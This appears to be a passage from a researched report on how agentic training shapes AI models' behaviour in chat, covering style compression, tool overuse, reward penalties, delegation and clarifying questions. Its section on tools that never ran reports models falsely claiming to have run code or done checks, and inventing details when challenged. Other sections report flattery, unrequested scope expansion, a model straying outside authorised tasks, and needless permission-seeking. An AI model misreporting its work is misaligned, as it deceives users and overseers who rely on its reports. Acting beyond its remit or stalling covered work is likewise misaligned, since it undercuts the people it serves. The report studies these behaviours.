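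This is the only experiment here that changed a reward and made a model's grammar more compressed. But leaving out "that" is a much milder change than writing "seam-shaped", and outsiders don't know whether commercial models were trained with a length penalty. Opus 5 is also hard to explain with this theory, because its replies are both dense and long. Three of the study's 45 coding sessions ended early because the model had written too much to the user, and all three were Opus 5's. A length penalty on reasoning text alone might produce this combination if the compressed wording carried over into the replies, which weren't penalized.

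### Copying, graders and preference training

Models may also pick up the style from other models, though the evidence for this is indirect. Developers often fine-tune new models on text from older ones, so a style could pass from one generation to the next, or from one company to another. The blogger cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, thinks that models trained partly on Claude's output, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, have picked up its voice. Sullivan and Koller found that initially identical models trained on the same problems drifted in different directions, so if two companies' models share the same odd expressions, copying is a more natural explanation than coincidence. But the models could also have learned those expressions from the same technical writing.

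Graders might reward precision over ease of reading. "Byte-identical" is more exact than "the same", and Deng points out that Claude can use precise terms from more fields than any one person knows. A language model acting as grader could interpret those terms too. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that language models can read text compressed beyond what people can follow, so such a grader might not detect that a report is hard for people to read. This makes the explanation plausible, but developers would need to test it by training one model with a grader that scores ease of reading and another with a grader that doesn't.

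Preference training could also make prose worse, because raters might like a striking phrase when it is rare, and a reward model trained on their choices would keep rewarding it long after users had tired of it. In *Claudialect*, the engineer Jadhav (2026) describes how each of Claude Code's verbal tics becomes a joke and then disappears with the next model. In one famous case from July 2025, Claude Code asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav believes that only a new model can change such phrases, but Anthropic's advice on mannered prose suggests that an instruction can suppress at least some of them.

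Preference training is a better explanation for metaphors and flattery than for compression. Since raters tend to favour longer replies, Clark and colleagues think pressure to compress is more likely to come from outcome-based training. cmart doubts that raters explain even the flourishes, because authors have competed for readers for centuries without ending up with Claude's style. Fable 5.1 uses few stock phrases but can be denser than Fable 5, which suggests that these features can change separately and may well have different causes.

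### Deng's translator and readers who learn the style

Deng and colleagues built a translator that turns Claudish into plain English and back. They described each direction in ordinary language, had larger models generate examples from the descriptions, and used the examples to train two small add-ons for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The translator therefore reflects its makers' idea of Claudish and doesn't measure how often Claude writes that way. It completed 100,747 translations between August 22 and September 2, 2026, but many may have been for fun, since people could also enter plain English to see it turned into Claudish.

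In the University of Waterloo interview, Deng argues that the style also has an advantage, because people who learn it can understand an agent's compressed output without repeatedly asking for a simpler explanation. Deng has started describing things as "gated" and "byte-identical", and has noticed others in the technology industry doing the same.

This is one expert's experience, and neither Deng nor Clark and colleagues measured how quickly or accurately people read the style. Learning it could help a programmer who reads agents' reports all day, because the same terms recur, but it would not help with labels that a model invents for a single task. Someone who asks a chatbot about their first dog twice a month has little chance to learn the style and no good reason to.

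## Do agentic models use tools when a direct answer would do?

A chatbot with web search has to decide whether to search before answering each message. Researchers call it tool overuse when the model searches but could have answered correctly without it. For example, the model saw many times in pretraining that cooked rice can be frozen, so someone who asks about it waits perhaps ten seconds longer for the same two sentences. The opposite mistake, underuse, is answering without a search that was needed. Asked what it costs to renew a passport, the model may give last year's fee, and the applicant then sends the wrong amount and gets the form back weeks later.

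The rule for when a model should ask a question also applies to tool calls, provided the tool would supply the right answer. Suppose a search takes ten seconds. If answering a question about rice without searching carries a 1% risk of a mistake that wastes ten minutes, the average loss is six seconds, so the model should answer directly. It should search before answering a passport question if a mistake would waste two weeks and has a 20% chance of happening, because the average loss is then nearly three days.

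Needless calls also cost money. Anthropic charges developers for the tokens in the tool descriptions, the calls and the results, plus a fee for each web search. Anthropic's product page *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists the model's prices as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, a 200-token answer costs 0.2 cents to write. If a search returns 10,000 tokens of web pages, reading them adds 2 cents, which makes the answer about eleven times as expensive before the search fee.

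Search is one of many tools in a modern chat app. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude's app to list its tools, and it listed 21, including some for weather, sports results, recipes, maps and earlier conversations.

Some users like the extras that tools can add to a reply. A TechRadar reviewer, testing Sonnet 5 in July 2026 with prompts that asked it to finish a job, was delighted when it put its recommended places on an interactive map and later added a weather report for the day of the trip. ChatGPT handled the same prompt about as well, but without the map. If the people who rate replies during preference training also like such extras, that training could encourage tool calls too, so frequent calls in chat don't necessarily come from training for autonomous work.

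### Developers' advice on tools

Customers' own instructions can cause Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to overuse tools. Earlier Claude models often failed to call tools when they should have, so customers wrote commands such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts, and Anthropic warns that the old commands may now make them call tools too often. It recommends plainer wording, and a description of when a tool would help instead of "If in doubt, use [tool]". A company that moved its chatbot to a newer model without changing the prompt could therefore see a sharp rise in searches, which softer wording might fix.

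Old prompts don't fully explain the increase in tool use. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes Sonnet 5 as more agentic by default than Sonnet 4.6, and quicker to use tools and check its own work. In agentic search and coding, it uses substantially more tools at high effort (the default) and above. With thinking turned off, it is less likely to search. The document does not say how many of the extra calls were needless, or whether people see them in ordinary conversation.

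At low effort, Fable 5.1 can make the opposite mistake, because it searches less than Fable 5 did and answers more from memory. Anthropic suggests raising the effort just for the affected turn, or adding an instruction to search for names from fields that change within months, such as AI models and developer tools, exactly as the user typed them. The instruction applies even when the model has partial knowledge of the subject, because that knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative. Lowering the effort to get faster replies may therefore also lead to more outdated answers.

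Some needless tool calls happen because the model lacks information about what the user can see. If an app hides command output, Fable 5.1 may run a command just to show the user something that never appears on the screen. Anthropic recommends telling the model what the app displays.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends "retrieval budgets", which limit how much the model looks up before it answers. These could reduce the unnecessary searches that GPT-5.5 sometimes makes at higher effort.

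Anthropic lists tool use in chat among the areas in which Sonnet 5.5 behaves differently from Sonnet 5. Willison's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model runs the free version of Claude's chat app, so many people will encounter any such change without knowing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) recommends the model for well-scoped everyday tasks, where a direct answer will often do. Developers can no longer prevent underuse by forcing the model to call a tool, because Sonnet 5.5 returns an error for such requests. They can only describe when they want it to search.

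### When delegating costs more than doing the work

An agent can also hand part of its job to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own instructions and history. This helps with large tasks that can be split into separate parts. On a small task, it adds work, because the subagent has to read files that the main agent may already have read, then write a report that the main agent has to read.

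Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 tends strongly to use subagents, and may start one to explore code when a single search command would be faster. Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. Anthropic suggests instructing Opus 5 to delegate only large, independent pieces of work. Under this instruction, the model should not delegate anything it could finish in a handful of tool calls, or use subagents to check its own work. Developers can also set hard limits on how many subagents run at once and how much they spend.

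Opus 5's habit of delegating to subagents is partly a side effect of a strength, since Anthropic also reports that the model coordinates teams of subagents well. With Fable 5.1, letting the main agent keep working while its subagents worked shortened coding tasks on average, at similar quality and cost. Anthropic manages the habit in Claude Code by including an extra instruction about delegation in the standard system prompt for Opus 5. Developers who write a different system prompt have to add such an instruction themselves. The problem can't arise in a chat app without subagents.

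Old instructions to verify work cause similar waste. Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, and Anthropic found that customers who removed instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" used fewer tokens with no loss in quality.

### How often do models call tools needlessly?

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define tool overuse in a way that researchers can measure. The model first answers a set of questions without tools, and α is the share it gets right. It then receives the tools, and β is the fraction of those correctly answered questions on which it now uses at least one. The overuse rate is

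*O* = α · β

If a model solves 80 of 100 problems unaided (α = 0.8) and then calls a tool on 50 of those 80 (β = 0.625), its overuse rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The rate cannot exceed α, so a more knowledgeable model has more opportunities for overuse.

Qian and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on school maths problems. Llama's overuse rate was above 50%. Using a tool sometimes led a model to a wrong answer on a problem it could solve alone.

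They also gave 50 problems that needed no tools to two agent systems built on GPT models, and told them to use tools only when necessary. One of them, AgentGPT, ran Python 16 times, sometimes writing code after it already had the answer. The other, XAgent, made 7 Python calls, 2 calls to its user interface and 35 to its file system, sometimes to save results redundantly. Both took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

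This definition relies on hindsight, so it probably overstates the avoidable waste. It makes sense for a model with a 60% chance of getting a sum right to use a calculator, but the definition counts this as overuse whenever the model's unaided attempt succeeds. Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B are older general-purpose models, so the results also support the finding by Zeng and colleagues that overuse doesn't require agentic training.

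Qian and colleagues reduced unnecessary tool use with supervised fine-tuning. Each training question mixed easy steps with steps that needed a calculation, a search or a question to the user, which they also treated as a tool. For every step, the training example explained why the model did or didn't need a tool. The fine-tuned models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, used tools 24% less, and their performance rose by over 37%. On two tests unlike the training questions, they kept their accuracy with a fifth of the tool calls.

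A model that doesn't call a tool has to do something else. Nvidia's *When2Call* benchmark (2025) includes cases where the model should ask for a missing detail or respond that none of its tools can help. Even models that were good at calling tools had considerable room for improvement. A test that only checks for correct calls would miss this weakness.

### Putting a price on each call

Developers can discourage needless tool calls by subtracting a little from the reward for each one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model is trained on an easy question and a hard one. The chances of success below are invented.

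| Question and approach | Chance of a right answer | Average reward, calls free | Average reward, 0.05 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, from memory | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Easy, one search | 92% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hard, from memory | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hard, one search | 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hard, three searches | 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

When tool calls carry no penalty, training favours the policy that searches most on both questions. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the best policy answers the easy question from memory and searches once on the hard one. An extra call is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than the penalty.

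Too high a penalty for tool calls causes underuse. At 0.6 per call, one search on the hard question would earn an average reward of 0.20, while guessing from memory would earn 0.30. A penalty can also stop a model from learning to search. If its poor early searches raise the chance of success only from 0% to 4%, a penalty of 0.05 makes the average reward for searching lower than the reward for giving up.

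*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* found a similar trade-off on questions about images. The model called few tools and explored less when it was rewarded only for tool use directly relevant to the answer, but it made many redundant calls when it was rewarded for any call.

The right training penalty on tool calls also depends on whether a user is waiting. Twenty searches for a slightly better answer may be worthwhile in an overnight research job but irritating in a conversation. If a developer trains with one fixed penalty, the model will search too little in the first case or too much in the second. The effort setting already works somewhat like an adjustable penalty, since Sonnet 5 uses more tools at high effort and Fable 5.1 uses fewer at low effort.

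Several research groups have trained models with penalties for tool use. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC-PO, a method that adds such a penalty to the reward and cuts redundant calls without reducing accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' efficiency reward had the same aim and cut tool use by more than 60%.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for calls above a budget. The budget depends on the number of calls in a reference solution, with some slack. If the model makes *n* calls and the budget is *B*, the reward changes by

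−*k* · max(0, *n* − *B*) / *B*

where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. With *k* = 0.2 and a budget of four, six calls cost 0.1 points, eight cost 0.2, and four or fewer cost nothing. The penalty offsets another part of the reward, which pays the model for covering the calls in the reference solution and would otherwise encourage it to make as many as possible.

The training also includes tasks that need no tool calls. The model earns 1 point on these if it makes no calls and 0 if it makes any. For chat, these tasks may matter more than the budget, because many everyday questions need no tool, and a model trained only on tasks that need tools has no chance to learn this.

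Other recent rewards still favour extra tool calls. *MATCH* (2026) gives a fixed penalty to a model that makes no call on a task that needs one, but neither rewards nor penalises surplus calls. The model therefore has no incentive to skip a call when the need for one is uncertain. *VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025) deducts 0.5 points when using a tool leads to a wrong answer on a question the model would have got right alone, and gives 0 when the model would have been wrong anyway. This discourages harmful calls, but does not penalise needless ones when the answer stays correct.

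Two more studies add to the mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning raises tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), tool use rose from less than one working call per attempt to about one on Countdown, a number puzzle. Accuracy also improved, and one call per puzzle is not excessive if it helps. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model answering questions about images started at about 0.63 calls per question and fell to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps. The paper attributes the drop to training that implicitly penalised needless calls. Both results come from puzzles and images. A direct test for chat would train copies of one model with and without a penalty for tool calls, then give them everyday questions with search switched on.

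### Claims about tools that never ran

Sometimes a model's answer includes a false claim that it used a tool. This is worse for the user than ordinary underuse of tools, because the claim is false evidence that the answer was checked.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run Python programs in tests where it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, it often made up more details to defend them. Transluce found false claims of this kind more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning training was the cause.

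*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) provides better evidence about the cause, though for a slightly different fault. It tested whether models would call a tool when they had none, or only unsuitable ones. As reinforcement learning improved the models' reasoning, they invented tool calls more often, even when they were trained only on maths, which is a clear case of interference. Attempts to reduce the invented calls also made the models less useful.

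Reports on later models describe narrower faults. When developers turn off thinking on Opus 5, it occasionally writes a tool call into its visible reply instead of sending it to the harness. The turn ends normally, but the call never runs, and the stray text stays in the history and affects later turns. Anthropic says this happens most in work with many tool calls, such as search. It mainly advises developers to keep thinking on and lower the effort to save money. For those who can't, it suggests telling the model to say so when no tool can do what the user asked.

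For agents that handle payments, or figures that other people rely on, Anthropic also supplies an instruction that the model may say it did a check only if a tool result in the same session showed it. Anthropic doesn't say how often its models make such false claims without the instruction. A harness records every tool call, so developers could measure this by comparing the claims in final reports with the log.

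Newer models may also invent parts of the tool calls they make. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add made-up fields when they call the file-editing tool in Pi, a coding harness. The edit is usually correct, but Pi rejects the call because of the extra fields and prompts the model to retry. Ronacher did not see this with older Claude models.

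According to Willison (2026), Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models specifically on the editing tools in Claude Code, so they now make more mistakes with tools of a different design. This is a conjecture, since only Anthropic can see the training. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model on a single editing tool and another on many, then giving both a tool that neither had used. If the conjecture is right, training a model with one set of tools can make it worse at using others, and a company that builds its own chat app around Claude could have the same problem. Anthropic can avoid this in its own app by matching the tools to the training.

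## Do agentic models press on when they should stop or ask?

An agent working on a task has to decide when to keep going, when to check with the user and when it has done enough. People who call a model pushy may be objecting to any of three behaviors. Persistence means carrying on until the task is done, even after setbacks. Initiative means acting without asking for confirmation. Scope expansion means doing work the user didn't ask for. A model can show one of these without the others, for example by working for hours on only the steps the user approved.

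Suppose the agent fixing the shop's refunds breaks two tests with its first edit. Trying again is useful persistence, but trying a fifteenth variation of an edit that can't work wastes money and the programmer's time. Choosing which of the two functions should stop adding tax is useful initiative, because the programmer can reverse the choice in a minute. The agent should ask before emailing every customer who received a wrong refund, because it can't take the email back. Scope expansion is harder to justify, since even a good addition gives the programmer more code to review. Some users do enjoy extras, though, like the TechRadar reviewer who loved Sonnet 5's map.

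Persistence matters less in chat, because the person decides after each reply whether to continue. But a model can still annoy people by taking initiative or doing more than they asked. Someone who asks whether a condolence letter sounds cold wants an opinion, not a rewritten letter. If the same person had asked the model to make the letter warmer and left it to work overnight, rewriting the letter would be right.

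### Defaults that change from one release to the next

Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6*, a tutorial for people who use the Claude app, warns that the model may act without asking for confirmation first. It also stays with hard problems longer and tries several approaches before checking in. Occasionally it gives more detail than the user needs or creates extra files. Anthropic suggests agreeing on when the model should check in, such as before it tries more than two or three approaches, and stepping in if it keeps trying variations of one idea. Guides for programmers describe the same three habits.

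The next Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8, seem to have asked more, judging by Mun logadan's fondness for them. Anthropic made initiative a selling point with Opus 5 in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the model "thoughtful and proactive" and describes a test in which it had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it couldn't view directly. Opus 5 wrote image-analysis software to extract the shapes from the raw pixels, then rebuilt the part. After reading this, Willison, who had not yet tried the model, said that Opus 5 might be "relentlessly proactive".

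According to Anthropic's guide for developers, Opus 5 can add steps that nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. The guide suggests instructing the model to deliver what the user asked for and make routine decisions alone, asking only if the user could have meant substantially different things. If the model sees a better approach, it should mention it in a sentence and carry on with the original task.

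Anthropic also calls Opus 5 its safest model yet at avoiding reckless actions with side effects that are hard to reverse. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model can add three unwanted features to a program without doing anything hard to reverse. A good result on reckless actions is therefore weak evidence of how often users will have to remove things they didn't want.

Fable 5.1 can do more than it was asked or stop too early. When building an open-ended feature, it may fix nearby code or extend behaviour that the user never mentioned. On complex jobs that run unattended, it may announce its next step without taking it, or ask permission for something the original request already covered, so the user has to type "go on". Anthropic notes that such pauses suit pair programming, where a person works alongside the model, but waste its ability to handle long tasks.

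Anthropic's remedy is an instruction that begins by telling Fable 5.1 that it is working autonomously and that the user isn't watching and can't answer. This opening accounts for most of the instruction's effect, so how readily the model asks questions depends heavily on whether a user seems to be present. The instruction makes an exception when the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking aloud, in which case the model should give its assessment and stop. Anthropic warns that the instruction may also make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and advises developers to test for this on their own tasks. In a chat product, it could suppress useful questions along with needless ones.

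GPT-6.2 Astra errs towards waiting. When the user's intent is unclear, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain where this habit came from, but it supplies instructions that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. They tell it to stop only if the scope changes significantly, it is truly blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next action would be destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also offers a tool that lets the model send a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking causes much less delay when the user is away.

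The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks (summarised by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both strong agents, yet both companies had to write instructions telling them to continue. This suggests that training for autonomous work doesn't simply make models bolder. The tendency to act has also gone up and down between releases, and a paragraph in the system prompt can change it, so it looks more like an adjustable default than an unavoidable result of agentic skill. However, the guides don't give rates for any of these behaviours.

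### How often Claude Code asks and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026, before Opus 5. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
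|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
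| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Excessive work, slowness and hanging together were a minor reason for interrupting Claude. Missing context and corrections were more common reasons, and in some of those cases a question from Claude might have prevented the interruption.

People who had used Claude for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. The experienced users also let Claude run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise Claude, from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

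The length of the longest turns also depends on users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. Some of the apparent increase in model persistence is probably due to users assigning bigger tasks.

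The figures don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have prompted some questions. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the figures show that a capable agent can ask often, but not how it would behave without that training.

### What makes a model keep exploring?

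In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested persistence more directly by letting open models decide when to stop. They gave each model a database and the name of a patient, a volunteer or a company, but no question to answer. The databases held hospital records, wearable sensor data and company accounts. Each model queried the data for as many rounds as it chose, then reported its findings. The researchers scored the reports against a checklist of facts that the data could support.

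Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in size improved accuracy by less than three percentage points, and versions that could read longer texts didn't consistently explore for longer. The newer Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next models explored for more rounds on two of the three databases, although they used only three to four billion parameters at a time. The researchers credit the newer models' training, which put more emphasis on reasoning and agentic work throughout.

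The newer models also seemed better at judging when to stop. The researchers measured how likely each model was to end its investigation after different numbers of rounds. For Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next, the likelihood rose steadily as information accumulated, while for Qwen2.5 it fluctuated. Training for agentic work may therefore teach a model both to continue and to stop once it has enough information. But many things changed between the generations, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between two copies of the same model trained differently.

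When the researchers gave a Qwen3-Next model a larger reasoning budget, it investigated company accounts for 12 rounds instead of 28. Its reports on the companies improved, but its reports on patients got slightly worse. A user who raises the effort setting to make a model more persistent may therefore get fewer actions with more thinking between them, at least with some models.

### Do models notice that a request is incomplete?

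A model can ask a useful question only if it notices that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice, using 500 real software problems that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o rewrote each problem as a vague summary, leaving out details such as error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user, with access to the original description.

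With no instructions about asking questions, the agents almost never asked any, however vague the summary. When the researchers required questions, every model solved more problems than it had from the summary alone, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, but it also took more steps, an average of 75 instead of 65.

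The researchers then mixed vague and complete problems and let the agent choose whether to ask questions. They told the agent in a neutral prompt that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a stronger one that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: failed to ask when needed | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask when needed | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
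| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask mainly replaced one kind of mistake with the other for most of them. Llama went from asking almost at random to asking nearly every time. Only Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

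Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question in this test, under any prompt. It solves the complete problems about as well as Sonnet 4, so coding skill alone doesn't determine whether a model asks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that Qwen doesn't ask because of how it was trained. In the compulsory test, it sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer and then searched the code for them anyway, as if following a fixed routine. One would expect this from a model that had practised on many similar tasks without a user, but the researchers didn't examine how Qwen was trained.

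Sonnet 4 learned about as much from the user as Qwen did in the compulsory test, but asked four questions on average instead of six. It explored the code first and then asked only for what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that a real user might not know. In practice the difference between the models could be larger or smaller, because the simulated user was unusually cooperative and the summaries omitted more technical detail than real vague reports do. The researchers also counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

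Newer models are good at finding out what a client wants when they have to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, under instructions to clarify the critical details, and then had to build the software with no further contact. In a separate run from the same starting point, it answered questions about the requirements, so the researchers could check its understanding without giving it hints for the build.

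GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on understanding and built software that passed every test for 67 of the 100 jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and its software passed for 63 jobs, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% and its software passed for 60. The pass rates have margins of error of about nine points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Across all nine models, those with higher understanding scores tended to build better software, although a generally stronger model would probably do better at both.

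Mun logadan found Opus 5 too ready to guess, but its *SWE-Clar* result suggests that it can ask good questions when its instructions require them. Any problem would then be in how readily it asks by default, which *SWE-Clar* doesn't measure because every agent had to ask for clarification before starting.

The software around a model can also determine which questions it asks. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves, and uses each reply to decide whether to ask another or stop. With the same underlying model, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than Claude Code or the OpenHands harness did. An older method, ClarifyGPT, also compares possible programs to find where they differ, but asks many unnecessary questions.

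### When the details arrive one message at a time

In conversation, people often mention a detail later rather than withhold it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a model's answers. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message.

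In one problem, a model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. Jay makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the model is told about the melting last and answers as soon as it can, it will answer three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 melt each hour, leaving 12. The early answer does no harm if the model starts again when it is told about the melting, but models often built on their earlier answer instead.

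Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when all the pieces came in a single message, so the split wording didn't cause the drop. In conversation, their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Splitting the instruction over just two messages was enough to cause the problem in the two models tested this way.

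Laban and colleagues trace the failures to premature answers, unsupported assumptions, reliance on earlier mistakes and overlong replies. People attribute similar faults to agentic models, but most of the models studied were general chat models that predate the recent push for autonomous work. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their single-message performance, much like GPT-4.1 (62%) and GPT-4o (58%). Reasoning training didn't cure the weakness, but it doesn't appear to have caused it either. However, the reasoning models wrote replies a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

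Restating everything at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77% on four of the tasks, but the model scored 93% when it had the full instruction from the start. When a chat has gone wrong, users may therefore get better results by starting a new one with all the details in the first message.

More recent models still have the problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test on five models. On a 100-point scale, the two newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost 14 and 16 points in conversation, compared with 19 for the much older GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for the small Qwen3-14B. The smaller losses of the two newest models compared with GPT-4o suggest that agentic training doesn't make models worse at this kind of conversation, though other improvements could have hidden some damage.

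The researchers also tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involve calling software functions but fell by 13 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of the program were useful. In a sample of conversations that had gone badly, replacing just one reply improved the result in 64% of cases. Part of that improvement came from giving the model another try, but in a smaller check the edit helped more than a plain rerun did. A premature answer can therefore hurt results several messages later, but replacing all the earlier replies isn't a reliable remedy.

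*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' questions, which are closer to everyday chat because people often ask chatbots about health. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on patients' opening questions and 59 on the next ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58 to 50. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to 9 by the second follow-up. Unlike Laban and colleagues' test, this one didn't present the same information in two ways, so the later questions may also have been harder.

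*UserBench* (2025), by Qian, Liu and colleagues, had models plan trips for simulated users who hinted at their preferences instead of stating them. A user who wanted a direct flight, for example, might say only that they keep a tight schedule and like to minimise travel time. The model could search for options, talk to the user or submit a choice. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time.

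The models were much better at using tools than at asking users what they wanted, so a model could make every tool call competently and still book the wrong flight. When allowed one choice for each part of the trip, GPT-4o made valid searches 82% of the time, but only 28% of its messages to the user successfully probed for a preference. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which did best at drawing out preferences, uncovered only 26% of them by asking. These models date from 2025, and the researchers designed the users to be indirect, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two skills.

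Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that such losses come from misunderstanding between user and model, and that the model's ability is intact. Models score well when they receive all the pieces at once, which supports this argument. If it's right, developers should be able to improve conversation by changing what they reward, without making the model more capable.

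### Rewarding the whole conversation

Preference training usually scores one reply at a time. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues argue that this encourages models to answer immediately rather than ask a question, because a direct answer looks more helpful to someone who judges only that reply. Training for chat can therefore make models reluctant to ask, as can training on agentic tasks with no user.

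Their alternative is to score a reply by what happens after it. The model writes a reply, and a second language model, playing the user, continues the conversation for a few turns. The training repeats this to sample several possible futures, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each conversation's score is

task score − min(*λ* · tokens, 1) + interaction score

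The task score measures the final result, such as how closely a document matches the one the simulated user had in mind. The middle term is a penalty for the text that the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1, and *λ* sets how fast the penalty grows with the amount of text. A language model judge gives the interaction score, from 0 to 1.

As an invented example, suppose a user asks for an article about optimism, and *λ* is 0.0001. If the model writes a draft immediately, the user has to correct its tone twice. The final article scores 0.5, the conversation takes 4,000 tokens and the judge gives the conversation 0.5, for a total of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.6. If the model first asks what tone the user wants, the article scores 0.6, the conversation takes 2,500 tokens and the judge gives it 0.8, for a total of 0.6 − 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.15. The model earns a higher reward by asking, although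 the question adds no text to the article. It would earn nothing for the same question in a task with no simulated user.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on document editing, coding and maths, and compared it with the same model given a prompt that encouraged questions. The trained model's task performance was 18.5% higher on average, the judge rated its interactivity 46.3% higher, and its conversations were shorter. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. Some of the gain in interactivity was expected, because the training used a similar rating as a reward.

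The better evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant without knowing which model it was. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. But Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and even after training it solved only 13% of the coding problems and about 16% of the maths problems. The study therefore can't show whether the same training would help or hinder a model that already does long coding tasks well.

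In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) give one copy of a model the complete request in a single message. They give another copy the same details spread over a conversation and train it to match the first copy's behaviour. In conversation, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-message performance, and their ability on single messages remained largely intact. So these small models already had most of the ability they needed to handle conversation.

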